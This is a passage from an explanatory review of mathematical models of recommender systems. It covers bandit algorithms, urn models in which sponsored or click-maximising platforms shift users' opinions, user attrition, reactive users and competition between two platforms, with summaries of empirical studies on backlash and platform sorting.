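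The conclusion still holds because each type is an ordinary bandit, so standard results apply. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) shows that regret with two arms is at most on the order of ln(T)/Δ + 1/Δ³. *Thompson Sampling* (2012) proved that, for yes-or-no rewards like these, the method's regret matches Lai and Robbins's lower bound. Under that bound, no algorithm that learns reliably in every such case can improve on the logarithmic rate.

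### The cost of early mistakes

Under decreasing influence, regret understates the loss from exploration. Nadkarni and colleagues compare the platform's policy with the best policy at each visit, assuming that both face the same urn. A mistake on the first visit therefore counts about as much as a mistake on the last, although the early mistake also affects who arrives later.

In case A, with an evenly split urn of 100 balls and 1,000 visits, a platform that knows the like probabilities from the start reaches 71% type 1 balls. One that shows items at random for the first 100 visits and then follows the best policy reaches 68%. Its regret is about 12.5 balls, but it finishes about 34 balls short of the first platform. The gap is larger than the regret because each type 1 ball it fails to gain early makes the next visitor a little more likely to be type 2, and a type 2 visit helps item 1 only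 40% of the time, compared with 90% for a type 1 visit.

If the same 100 random visits came at the end, the loss would be 1.3 percentage points instead of 3.1, but the visits would be useless because the platform would have no time left to apply what it had learned. Under constant influence, 100 random visits at the start lead to a final loss of only about a tenth of a percentage point, because later visits reverse nearly all of the initial loss.

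A platform facing opinions that harden has to explore exactly when exploring does the most harm. Explore-then-commit does all of its exploring then, whereas Thompson sampling can stop experimenting on one type of user as soon as the evidence for that type is clear. Nadkarni and colleagues simulated cases A to D, averaging each over 1,000 runs of 1,000 visits. Thompson sampling ended with more type 1 users and less regret than explore-then-commit, even though they had tried every possible m and given explore-then-commit the best one.

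With three to five items, Thompson sampling brought roughly 80% of the simulated population to item 1. There is no regret bound for that version.

### Can the platform see a user's type?

The best policy treats the two types separately, so the platform has to know what each user prefers before it recommends anything. Nadkarni and colleagues leave hidden types to later work, but their formula can be used to calculate how much a platform loses if it can't tell users apart and has to use the same mix of items for everyone. In case A, its best option is to push item 1, which gives 67% instead of 80%. In case D, its best option is to show everyone item 2, which gives 80% instead of 86%. The platform loses nothing in cases B and C, because the best policy there is the same for both types.

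Real platforms fall somewhere in between, since they can guess preferences from past behaviour. A grocery app with a year of someone's coffee orders can probably guess well. A person's view on a new tax is harder to infer, and a platform trying to change that view needs to detect when it has succeeded.

### Do like probabilities stay fixed?

In the model, users can change type, but each type's probability of liking a given item is fixed. A user who remains type 2 has the same probability of liking item 1 on the hundredth showing as on the first.

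*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of assumption with comics. Participants read 50 comics, ten from each of five series, and rated each on a nine-point scale. One group of 40 saw the series in rotation, while another of 38 saw the same comics with all ten from each series in a row. If preferences were fixed, the two groups' average ratings should have been about the same.

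People rated the same comics differently depending on when they saw them, even though the session took less than half an hour. Liberal political comics scored 0.57 points higher in rotation than in blocks, conservative ones 0.45 higher and family comics 0.29 higher. The other two series showed no clear difference. But people who rarely read comics preferred the rotation in all five series, while daily readers preferred the blocks in all five. The design can't fully separate boredom with a series from general tiredness, because each block came at only one point in the session.

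Pushing an item means showing it repeatedly, so it matters to a sponsor if repetition makes users like the item less. In case B, type 2 users like item 1 60% of the time. If repetition lowered that to 40%, pushing would still be the best policy, but the long-run share of type 1 users would fall from 86% to 80%. The platform should switch to showing type 2 users their favourite item only if the figure fell below 30%. The best policy is therefore fairly robust to this effect, as long as the like probabilities don't sum to nearly 1, but the predicted share of supporters is less robust.

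Users may also resist on purpose by consuming less, as the simulated user in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* does. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) derives a long-run outcome in which the recommendations no longer directly affect such a user's opinion. The urn model can't represent this resistance because it assumes that every visitor looks at the item and responds.

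### Does a dislike help the other side?

The assumption of decreasing influence is plausible for two restaurants competing for the same diners, since a bad review of one may help the other. It is much more doubtful for political opinions, where it implies that a supporter of item 1 who dislikes the case for item 2 adds to the support for item 1. Political scientists call this backlash, or a backfire effect, and have had trouble finding evidence of it.

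Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, with nearly 4,000 participants in total by the corrected counts in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*. They separately estimated how messages for and against each policy affected people who started on different sides. Of the 24 estimates, 23 were in the direction of the message, and the exception was small and well within the margin of error.

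Some of Guess and Coppock's comparisons are close to what the platform does to type 1 users in case D. Supporters of a higher minimum wage who watched two videos against it then named an hourly minimum about $1.70 lower than supporters who watched one video from each side. Supporters of gun control who read evidence that it doesn't work became 7 to 8 percentage points less likely to favour stricter laws. Guess and Coppock point out that averages can't rule out backlash in some individuals, and that people might react differently in a real argument than when reading a dry summary of research.

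In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2025) asked people which political issue they cared about most, then used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against each person's position. Short, neutral counter-arguments didn't harden views on average, and a full paragraph of polite disagreement softened them slightly. Vitriolic attacks made people's positions more extreme in both experiments that used them, but made people more determined to defend those positions in only one.

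Other evidence that people move away from views or sources they dislike is similarly thin. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, reports that experiments haven't reliably found this effect, though it cites one follow-up with weak evidence of it when strong disagreement and ideological difference coincide. The best-known contrary result comes from a 2018 field experiment on Twitter by Bail and colleagues. According to *Perspective-taking to Reduce Affective Polarization on Social Media* (2021), Republicans who followed a bot that reposted liberal accounts expressed more conservative views afterwards, while the views of Democrats who followed a conservative bot didn't change.

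A sponsor that wanted to use backlash would therefore have to show its supporters the other side's most insulting advocates, because the other side's ordinary arguments would be more likely to win over some of those supporters. The model can't represent this distinction because it includes only one kind of dislike.

Constant influence doesn't depend on backlash, because a type 1 user who dislikes item 2 stays as she was. The odd policy in case D is still the best one, but now because users who dislike their own favourite change sides. A bad cup of coffee might well have that effect, but a weak argument for something people already believe probably doesn't. In Guess and Coppock's experiments, messages that people agreed with tended to move them slightly further in the same direction.

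If dislikes had no effect on opinion, pushing item 1 would be the best policy in every case under either influence rule, and the whole population would eventually prefer it. Most items presumably fall somewhere between that and the original model. Suppose, under constant influence, that only a fraction r of the users who dislike their favourite change sides. In case D, showing type 1 users item 1, their favourite, then loses 0.3r of a ball per visit, while showing them item 2 loses 0.1, so the platform should go back to showing them item 1 once r falls below one third. In case A, showing type 2 users their favourite wins 0.4r of a ball per visit, while showing them item 1 wins 0.2, so the platform should push item 1 on everyone once r falls below one half.

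## How a platform maximises popularity, and why this also moves opinions

In the previous section, users kept arriving whatever the platform showed them. Suppose now that nobody pays the platform to promote item 1 and that it tries only to get as many likes as possible. Its recommendations then affect which users arrive next, which stay and, in most models, what opinions they form.

### Satisfied users attract more users like them

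*Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities* (Shah, Blanchet and Johari, 2019) studies a platform whose past successes determine its future visitors. For example, a news site whose readers like its liberal articles will attract more liberal readers. Each person visits once, and the platform picks an item without knowing what the visitor prefers. A visitor who prefers item a likes it with probability μ_a, and other visitors never like it.

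With m items, the probability that the next visitor prefers item a is

N_a^α / (N_1^α + N_2^α + … + N_m^α),

where N_a is the number of likes item a has received so far, plus a starting value for its initial popularity.

The exponent α sets how strongly success attracts similar visitors. Suppose N is 30 for item 1 and 10 for item 2. At α = 0, past likes don't matter, and the next visitor prefers item 1 with probability 50%. This probability rises to 63% at α = 0.5, 75% at α = 1 and 90% at α = 2. At α = 1, the model works like an urn in which each like adds a ball.

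In the long run, the platform does best by finding the item with the highest μ and showing it to everyone. This disappoints early visitors who prefer something else, but each like brings in more people who prefer the best item, until they make up almost the whole audience. In this model each person visits only once, so nobody changes their mind, and the audience's opinions shift only because different people arrive.

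### How a standard algorithm gets stuck with the wrong audience

The platform first has to learn which item is best. UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", is a standard bandit algorithm for this. At visit t it gives each item the score

share of showings that earned a like + √(γ ln t / number of showings),

where γ is a constant, and shows the item with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. In an ordinary bandit, the bonus brings the algorithm back to a neglected item often enough to correct a bad start, and regret grows only logarithmically.

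In Shah and colleagues' model, a bad start is much harder to correct. If UCB shows the best item to people who happen to prefer another, the best item's score falls and UCB shows it less. The other item collects likes, which bring in more people who prefer it. Shah and colleagues prove that, for any α above zero, there is a positive probability that the best item never gets a like. Regret is then linear, meaning it grows in proportion to the number of visits.

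The simulations use two items with μ_1 = 0.5 and μ_2 = 0.3, equal starting popularity of 1, α = 1 and γ = 3. If item 1 is unlucky and gets no likes in the first 10,000 visits, item 2 will have about 2,900 by then. Item 2's popularity draws visitors who prefer it, so only about one visitor in 2,900 will prefer item 1. UCB will still show item 1 about 37 more times over the next 10,000 visits, but the chance that at least one of those showings earns a like is roughly 0.4%.

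Explore-then-commit doesn't solve the problem either, because one item can build up a large lead in likes during the random phase. In the simulations it did about as badly as UCB.

Shah and colleagues' remedy, Balanced Exploration, shows the item with the fewest likes so far until every item has reached a target number of likes, set slightly above ln T for T visits. From then on it shows only the item that needed the fewest showings to reach the target. Keeping the items level on likes keeps the audience balanced, which makes the comparison fair. In the two-item example, item 1 needs about 4 showings per like and item 2 about 6.7, so reaching a target of 50 likes takes roughly 200 showings for item 1 and 333 for item 2. The platform then shows only item 1, and after about 1,000 more visits 90% of visitors prefer it.

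The table gives the rate at which regret grows with T:

| Strength of attraction | UCB | Explore-then-commit | Balanced Exploration | Best possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α between 0 and 1 | T | at least T^(1−α) × (ln T)^(α/(1−α)) | about T^(1−α) × (ln T)^α | T^(1−α) × (ln T)^α |
| α = 1 | T | at least a power of T | about (ln T)² | (ln T)² |
| α above 1 | T | T | about (ln T)^α | (ln T)^α |

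Even the best possible algorithm has higher regret than in an ordinary bandit, where regret grows like ln T. To rule out a weaker item, an algorithm has to collect around ln T likes for it, and those likes keep attracting visitors who prefer that item for the rest of the run. This effect may be weaker in practice than in the model, since real visitors might respond only to recent likes.

A platform can sometimes earn more likes by pushing one item, even when it sees what each user prefers. Showing users their favourites earns the most likes on the next visit. But in case B of the urn model, this policy settles at 85 likes per hundred visits, while pushing item 1 settles at nearly 86, because it leaves more of the easily pleased type 1 users. The gain is tiny and appears only once about 83% of users are type 1, but a patient enough platform would push item 1 even if no sponsor paid it to.

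### When disappointed users leave for good

That calculation assumes that disappointed users keep coming back. Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022) drop this assumption in *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits*. In their model, each user gets a series of recommendations and clicks on each with probability P. Whenever she doesn't click, she leaves for good with probability Λ.

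If all users are alike, the platform should always show the category of content with the highest value of

P / (Λ(1 − P)).

A user leaves after each recommendation with probability Λ(1 − P), so she sees 1/(Λ(1 − P)) recommendations on average. She clicks on a fraction P of them, so the platform can expect P/(Λ(1 − P)) clicks from her before she leaves.

The category with the most clicks per showing may therefore be the wrong choice. Suppose users click on celebrity gossip 60% of the time and leave the platform half the times they don't click. They click on recipes 50% of the time, but leave only one in ten times they don't click. A user shown only gossip clicks 3 times on average before leaving, while a user shown only recipes clicks 10 times.

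Pushing a sponsor's item can also reduce likes by more than it appears to. In case B, where type 2 users like item 1 60% of the time and their favourite 70%, pushing item 1 reduces a type 2 user's likes by 14% on a single visit. Over her whole time on the platform, the reduction is 36%, because she likes less of what she sees and also leaves sooner. The 36% holds for any Λ, as long as it is the same for both items.

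With several types of user, the platform also has to work out whom it is dealing with. In one of Ben-Porat and colleagues' examples, users leave the first time they don't click, and the click probabilities are:

| | Type x (40% of users) | Type y (60% of users) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Category 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Category 2 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Category 2 is the better first recommendation, since 39.4% of users click on it, compared with 36.8% for Category 1. But each click on Category 2 makes it slightly more likely that the user is type x, who prefers Category 1. The best policy is to show Category 2 six times and then switch to Category 1. In this example, switching gains fewer than two clicks per 100,000 users over always showing Category 2. More generally, Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the best policy never switches more than once if there are two user types and two categories, and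 users leave at the first recommendation they don't click on. A platform that has to learn the probabilities can keep its regret to the order of √T × ln T over T users.

The mix of users also changes as some leave. If the platform showed only Category 1, 79% of the users remaining after three recommendations would be type x, up from 40% at the start. A survey of those users would show a large shift in taste even though nobody had changed their mind.

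### How chasing clicks changes minds

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, follow a single user who does change her mind. Her opinion on some issue lies between −1 and +1, and a news aggregator sends her one article at a time, either for the issue (+1) or against it (−1). In their main simulations, her opinion after each article is

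0.15 × her initial opinion + 0.70 × her current opinion + 0.15 × the article's position.

A user clicks on an article with probability (1 + opinion × position)/2. A user with opinion 0.6 therefore clicks on 80% of favourable articles and 20% of unfavourable ones. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out what one already believes. The aggregator has access only to her clicks, not her opinion. It shows the position with the better click record so far with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε, where ε is 0.05.

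The weight on her current opinion only slows things down. In the long run, her opinion is a mix of her initial opinion and the average article, with a weight w on the articles. Here w is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.15), or one half. If the aggregator settles on favourable articles, her opinion ends up on average at

(1 − w) × initial opinion + w × (1 − 2ε).

If it settles on unfavourable ones, the second term is subtracted instead of added.

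A user who starts mildly in favour, at 0.3, ends up at either 0.60 or −0.30, depending largely on luck with the first few clicks. She clicks on 77% of articles in the first case and about 64% in the second, compared with 50% if the aggregator picked articles at random. Across most settings and starting points, users ended up with more extreme opinions than they began with. Luck matters less for users with strong initial views. In simulations with w at one third, users who started beyond 0.45 in either direction nearly always got articles from their own side.

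The mechanism is clearest for a neutral user. At the start she clicks on half of the articles whatever their position, so the aggregator has no preference to satisfy. By the end her opinion has moved to 0.45 or −0.45 and she clicks on 70%, an increase that comes entirely from the change in her opinion.

The aggregator can reduce its influence by choosing more articles at random, but this loses clicks. Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.20 lowers the neutral user's shift by a third, from 0.45 to 0.30. The gain in clicks over random articles falls from 20 percentage points to 9, because it is proportional to the square of the shift. A platform that cares only about clicks therefore has a strong reason to keep ε low.

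Rossi and colleagues assume that every headline moves the user's opinion, even if she doesn't click on it. They consider this cautious, since opinions would become even more biased if only the articles she chose to read affected her. The model also leaves out the influence of other people, which is probably a larger omission. Rossi and colleagues cite research on Facebook in which social connections filtered political content more than the algorithm did.

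### Large individual changes that a survey can miss

If chance moves some users' opinions one way and others' the opposite way, the overall distribution of opinions may change little. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Pagan and Lanzetti, 2024) gives an example in which a population's opinions are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and then each opinion changes sign. People's opinions move by 1 on average, half the length of the scale, but the distribution stays exactly the same.

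They compare this to the American presidential elections of 1960 and 1964. The Democrats won both, although several western states switched to them and several southern states switched away. The comparison is loose, because the first result was extremely close and the second was a landslide.

Recommendations can produce a milder version of the reversal. In the full paper of the same name, Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023) use Rossi and colleagues' rule for opinions, but let recommendations fall anywhere on the scale. In the simplest case, the system gives each user one random recommendation and never changes it. The user's opinion ends up at (1 − w) × initial opinion + w × recommendation.

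Suppose that initial opinions and recommendations follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. The results for different values of w are:

| Weight on recommendations, w | Typical individual shift | Final standard deviation of opinions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 1.27 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

The typical shift is the root mean square. At w = 1, users abandon their initial opinions entirely, yet the overall spread doesn't change. The final spread is also the same at w = 0.1 and w = 0.9, although individuals move nine times as far at 0.9. To tell these two cases apart, a pollster would have to question the same people each year rather than a fresh sample.

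The effect depends on recommendations resembling the opinions users already hold, and on users being only weakly attached to their initial opinions. When Lanzetti and colleagues simulated a system that kept trying new recommendations and returned to the best-received ones, individual opinions again shifted a lot while the overall distribution changed little. This difference shrank as they gave initial opinions more weight. Pagan and Lanzetti acknowledge that data to test the model are scarce, so the model shows only that a stable overall distribution is weak evidence that individual opinions are stable.

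### Users who click less when their views drift

Users in these models do not respond when their opinions drift. Two models from 2025 instead have *reactive* users, who notice the drift and click less. In both, an article affects a user only if she clicks on it, and her opinion moves back towards its starting point when she stops clicking.

The simulated user in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* would drift from an opinion of −1 to about 0.38 if she clicked on everything. Quitting the platform undoes the drift, but she loses the benefit of reading. When she cared equally about reading and about keeping her opinion, she got the best overall result from a third option, cutting back only when her opinion was more than 0.1 from where it began. With this option, her opinion still swings while she reads but ends each period within 0.1 of its starting point. If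 reading made up more than about 58% of what she cared about, even clicking on everything would be better for her than quitting.

A user who stops clicking on recommendations is still influenced by friends who keep reading them. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, a user divides her probability of clicking by a fixed factor each time her opinion is too far from its starting point. If constant clicking would take her beyond her tolerance, this probability eventually falls to zero. In one simulated case, everyone's opinion starts at −1 and the platform recommends +1. The model's formulas give a long-run opinion of about 0.02 for a user who keeps clicking 90% of the time and about −0.78 for a reactive user, who therefore avoids most of the drift.

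This defence also requires her to remember what she used to think and to notice that her opinion has changed, which is hard when the change is gradual. It works only if articles she doesn't click have no effect on her. If a headline is enough to influence her, as Rossi and colleagues assume, she has to stop looking at the feed altogether.

The platform gets fewer clicks from a reactive user, though one such user among a hundred barely changes its total. It can also recover some of those clicks by testing other content. In simulations, this made it more likely to find recommendations close to the user's own opinion, and she cut back less on clicking. A platform seeking popularity can make that adjustment freely, but a platform with a sponsor would give up some of what the sponsor wants.

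### Recommendations that follow a user's friends

*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) uses friends to counteract the recommender. Its model also includes content creators, who adjust what they publish to suit their audiences. A system that shows each user the creators closest to her opinion keeps showing her much the same ones. She moves towards them, they move towards their followers, and the population splits into clusters.

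The proposed system instead recommends creators near the average opinion of the user and everyone who influences her through a chain of at most d links. At d = 0, the average includes only her own opinion. At d = 1, it also includes the opinions of the people who influence her directly, and at d = 2, those of the people who influence them.

In a simulation with 600 users and 50 creators, d = 0 produced tight clusters around creators. At d = 6 the clusters mostly disappeared, but satisfaction, measured by how close the content was to each user's opinion, fell sharply. The best balance was d = 3, which reduced clustering a good deal and kept satisfaction high. Schüepp and colleagues also tested d = 0 and d = 3 on a real network of 4,039 Facebook users, but they had to invent the users' opinions, giving similar ones to people in the same community.

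Part of the result follows from the model's assumptions. The weights on friends and on recommendations add up to a fixed total, so increasing friends' influence reduces that of recommendations. Satisfaction falls as d rises, so a platform that wanted only popularity would choose d = 0. A higher d also shifts users' opinions, drawing them towards the average opinion of the people around them.

### Paid and unpaid influence

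A sponsored feed therefore has to be compared with an unpaid feed that moves opinions too. Rossi and colleagues' model makes the comparison easy. Suppose a sponsor pays the aggregator to show favourable articles 95% of the time, whatever the user clicks on. Without the sponsor, the aggregator shows articles from the user's own side 95% of the time. With w at one half, the long-run results for three users are:

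| Initial opinion | Opinion and click rate, sponsored | Opinion and click rate, unpaid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.45, 70% | 0.45 or −0.45, 70% |
| −0.3 | 0.30, 64% | −0.60, 77% |
| −0.8 | 0.05, 52% | −0.85, 88% |

Compared with a feed that picks articles at random, both systems move each neutral user's opinion by 0.45, and the sponsor pays to choose the direction. Across many neutral users, the unpaid system moves about half each way, so the average opinion stays at zero. The sponsored system moves the average to 0.45 without losing any clicks. If users already lean against the sponsor, sponsorship lowers the click rate by 14 percentage points for those who start at −0.3 and by 36 for those who start at −0.8.

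The sponsor's apparent influence also depends on the baseline used for comparison. The user who starts at −0.3 and ends at 0.30 has moved by 0.6. But without the sponsor she would have ended at −0.60, so the payment made a difference of 0.9.

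## Two platforms pushing in opposite directions

One sponsor may pay a platform to promote item 1 while a competitor pays another platform to promote item 2. Nadkarni and colleagues sketch a two-platform game in which platform 1 tries to get as many type 1 users as possible, platform 2 tries to get as few as possible, and neither earns anything from popularity itself.

### How users choose between the platforms

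Each platform has a popularity score with each type of user. An arriving user picks each platform with a probability equal to its share of the two platforms' combined score with her type. If she likes what the platform shows her, its score with her type rises by one. If she dislikes it, the other platform's score with her type rises by one.

Suppose two grocery apps compete for coffee drinkers. Among those who prefer brand 2, app 1 has a score of 30 and app 2 has a score of 20, so the next customer who prefers brand 2 opens app 1 with probability 60%. If app 1 shows her brand 1 and she dislikes it, the scores become 30 and 21, and the probability for the next brand 2 drinker falls to 59%, whereas a like would have raised it to 61%.

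The same response also changes the mix of types, under either of the influence rules from the single-platform model. A type 2 user who dislikes item 1 on platform 1 therefore hurts that platform in two ways, by strengthening item 2 and by sending future type 2 users to the rival. Nobody can leave both platforms, so every visit that one loses goes to the other. A user who changes type takes on the habits of her new type, because the model doesn't record which platform she used before.

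### Which platform leads among which users

Platform 1's best shaping policy is to show item 1 to any type whose two like probabilities add up to more than 1, and item 2 to any other type. Platform 2's best policy is the opposite, so the two platforms always show a given type different items, one of which is that type's favourite. The platform that shows the favourite gets fewer dislikes, so it leads among users of that type.

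Easily pleased users get their favourite from the platform that promotes it. Users who are hard to please get theirs from the platform trying to turn them against it, because it may disappoint them.

If one type is easy to please and the other is hard to please, the same platform shows both types their favourites and leads among both. Nadkarni and colleagues call this a uniform population. In their simulation of case A, where the like probabilities (b11, b12, b21, b22) are (0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6), platform 1 had most of the users after 1,000 visits. Most users were type 1, but by a smaller majority than without platform 2. With (0.7, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9), type 1 is hard to please, and platform 2 led instead.

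If both types are easy to please, or both are hard to please, each platform leads among a different type. Nadkarni and colleagues call this a polarized population. With (0.7, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8), both types are easy to please, so platform 1 shows everyone item 1, platform 2 shows everyone item 2, and each attracts the users who already prefer its item. With (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6), both are hard to please and the audiences swap. Platform 1 is trying to promote item 1, but it shows everyone item 2 and attracts mainly people who prefer item 2.

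### How large the lead is

Nadkarni and colleagues describe these outcomes from simulations and give no formula for the size of each audience. The calculation below is not in their paper. They write out the popularity update only for visits to platform 1, so the calculation assumes that visits to platform 2 follow the mirror image of that rule.

For one type of user, let D1 be the chance that she dislikes what platform 1 shows her, and D2 the chance that she dislikes what platform 2 shows her. (These are different from d1 and d2, which measure how often a visit helps the other item.) If s is platform 1's share of this type's visits, platform 1 loses points to its rival at a rate of s × D1 and gains them at a rate of (1 − s) × D2. The two rates balance when

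s = D2 / (D1 + D2).

With (0.7, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8), type 1 users dislike platform 1's choice 30% of the time and platform 2's 50% of the time, so platform 1 gets 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, of their visits. Type 2 users dislike platform 1's choice 40% of the time and platform 2's 20% of the time, so platform 1 gets 0.2/0.6, or 33%, of theirs.

These shares determine the long-run mix of opinions. A type 1 visit helps item 2 if the user dislikes item 1 on platform 1 or likes item 2 on platform 2, which happens with probability d1 = 0.625 × 0.3 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.375. The same calculation for type 2 gives d2 = 0.333. The share of type 1 users settles at 0.333/(0.375 + 0.333), or 47%.

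The long-run results for all four simulated cases are:

| b11, b12, b21, b22 | Platform 1 shows | Platform 1's share of type 1 visits | Platform 1's share of type 2 visits | Type 1 users, platform 1 alone | Type 1 users, both platforms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6 | Favourites | 86% | 67% | 80% | 70% |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 | Each type the other's item | 25% | 13% | 75% | 33% |
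| 0.7, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 | Everyone item 1 | 62.5% | 33% | 67% | 47% |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | Everyone item 2 | 33% | 67% | 67% | 50% |

Platform 1 loses only 10 percentage points when platform 2 arrives in the first case, but 42 in the second, where it relies on showing people things they dislike. Without a rival, it could do that to every user, but once platform 2 offers the same users their favourites, most of them go there, and likes rise from 15 to 73 per hundred visits. Competition doesn't help users in the first case, where platform 1 would show everyone their favourites anyway and the arrival of platform 2 lowers likes from 84 to 72.

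Statisticians know the formula for s from clinical trials. Zhang's *Adaptive Allocation Theory in Clinical Trials* reviews a 1978 design in which a ball drawn from an urn determines each patient's treatment. A success adds a ball for the same treatment, and a failure adds one for the other. This is the popularity update with treatments in place of platforms and successes in place of likes, and it has the same long-run share.

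Zhang also covers an older, simpler rule that gives the next patient the same treatment after a success and the other treatment after a failure. This rule leads to the same long-run share with much less random variation. So the formula would also describe a user who returned to a platform after a like and switched after a dislike, as long as she didn't change type.

### The wording for the split case

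Nadkarni and colleagues write that after 1,000 visits in the (0.7, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8) simulation, the "vast majority" of type 1 users were using platform 1, and the same was true of type 2 users and platform 2. The calculation gives much smaller majorities of 62.5% and 67%.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. If both platforms start with one point among type 1 users, platform 1's expected share of the points after 20 type 1 visits is 61%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. After 500 visits, the standard deviation is below 3 percentage points. If each platform started with more points, the shares would stay closer to even for longer. Perhaps the simulations updated platform 2's score differently. For example, if only likes counted, platform 1's share of type 1 visits would keep rising towards 100%.

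Chance matters much more in the early stages. *Response-adaptive randomization* (Zhang, 2014) describes a trial that used the urn rule to compare ECMO with conventional therapy. It stopped after 12 infants. The 11 given ECMO survived and the one given conventional therapy died, so the trial provided very little evidence about either treatment's survival rate. Zhang attributes this to the small sample, the rule's high variability, and its dependence on the balls initially in the urn. A new platform's early market share could be just as poor a measure of how much users like it.

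### Should a platform soften its policy to keep users?

Platform 1 loses type 2 users by pushing item 1 on them, but in the (0.7, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8) case it would persuade fewer people if it showed them item 2 instead. Although its share of their visits would rise from a third to a half, it would no longer show any of them item 1, and the share of users who are type 1 would fall from 47% to 35%.

The same holds for any like probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, if each platform keeps to a fixed policy. Whatever platform 2 does, platform 1 can increase the fraction of a type's visits on which users see item 1 only by showing item 1 more often. Some of those users then go to platform 2, but too few to cancel the increase. Whether more exposure to item 1 helps platform 1 depends, as before, on whether that type's like probabilities add up to more than 1. The single-platform policy therefore remains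 best for each platform, so the two policies together are an equilibrium.

Nadkarni and colleagues make this point only for the uniform case, where platform 1 uses the same policy to raise its popularity and shape opinions. In the split case, it holds only because the platforms place no value on the visits they lose, and they would value those visits if each one also earned money.

### How much depends on the way users choose

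The moderate leads in the table come from the rule that a dislike benefits the rival. If dislikes had no effect and users liked both platforms equally often, popularity would develop as in Pólya's classic urn, which gains only balls of the colour drawn. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, explains that the final share is then random, which economists call "lock-in". If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the final share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%.

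Adding even a few balls of the other colour removes the randomness from the long-run split. In Pemantle's example, each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other, and the urn ends up evenly split, though this can take an extremely long time. Suppose users dislike each of two platforms on one visit in 1,001, and one platform starts with seven of the ten popularity points. After a million visits, it would still have more than 69% of the points on average. The long-run formula is therefore little help in predicting the next few years for platforms that rarely disappoint users.

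Other rules give the better platform a larger lead. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) study users who keep shifting their time towards the service that suits them better, while each service improves its predictions for the users it has. They prove that in any outcome that recovers from small disturbances, each group of users uses only one service. The result differs because users in their model respond to average quality. A single bad recommendation doesn't send anyone to a worse service, so even a small advantage keeps growing.

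If users chose this way while both platforms kept their shaping policies, the (0.7, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8) case would end with each platform serving only the users who already preferred its sponsor's item. Opinions would still change, because some users would dislike the item they had preferred. The share of type 1 users would settle at 40%.

*A dynamical model of platform choice and online segregation* (Banisch, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule that falls between these two. Users usually choose the platform that has rewarded them most, but sometimes try others. At the setting used in the paper's simulations, a type 1 user who knew that she liked platform 1's choices 70% of the time and platform 2's 50% of the time would pick platform 1 on about 83% of visits. If type 2 users chose the same way, the share of type 1 users would be about 44%. Across the three rules, platform 1's share of type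 1 visits ranges from 62.5% to 100%, while the share of type 1 users falls only from 47% to 40%.

Banisch and colleagues' own model has no recommendations, and its users' opinions never change. Users value approval from people who agree with them, but they also value a mix of views, with μ setting how much the mix counts. Banisch and colleagues also find two outcomes: either opposing camps use separate platforms, or both camps share a single large platform while the other platforms become small and one-sided.

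When μ is between 0.5 and 0.64, users would be better off together, but separation is the only stable outcome. Between 0.64 and 0.79, both outcomes are stable, so which one emerges can depend on history. In Nadkarni and colleagues' model, whether the audiences split depends only on the like probabilities, so we can't infer from a split that anybody paid to create it.

### Split audiences and split opinions

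An audience can split without its opinions becoming more extreme. In the (0.7, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8) case, the two types end up nearly equal in number, and each user is simply one type or the other. *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* (2019) describes the opposite case, in which two influencers with different aims take turns at random addressing the whole population. If their messages are similar enough, people end up in two directly opposed camps even though there are no separate audiences.

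Recent data on American politics look more like a split in audiences. *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared the news links shared on six platforms around the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. On Twitter, now X, left and centre-left sources fell from 64% of rated links in 2020 to 44% in 2024. The news sources that got the most engagement on Twitter in 2020 were more similar to Bluesky's in 2024 than to X's. Bluesky's users leaned strongly left and Truth Social's leaned far right, while YouTube's were more evenly spread.

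The people who stayed on Twitter did not drift systematically towards the opposite side, although their views became more varied. When Di Martino and colleagues combined the 2024 users of Twitter and Bluesky, the spread of political leanings looked much like Twitter's in 2020. They call this comparison qualitative, but it suggests that much of the change came from people moving between platforms rather than changing their minds. They inferred each user's leaning from the news the user shared and didn't measure what the platforms recommended, so the data can't show whether any platform was trying to shape opinions.

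## When each platform weighs payment against audience

In the previous section, each platform could stick to its best shaping policy because a lost visit cost it nothing. This section assumes that each visit also earns money. Nadkarni and colleagues left this version of the game open, and nobody seems to have published a solution, but a symmetric case is simple enough to solve by hand. The calculation below, which is not in their paper, combines their formula for the long-run share of type 1 users with the audience formula from the previous section.

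### The choice each platform faces

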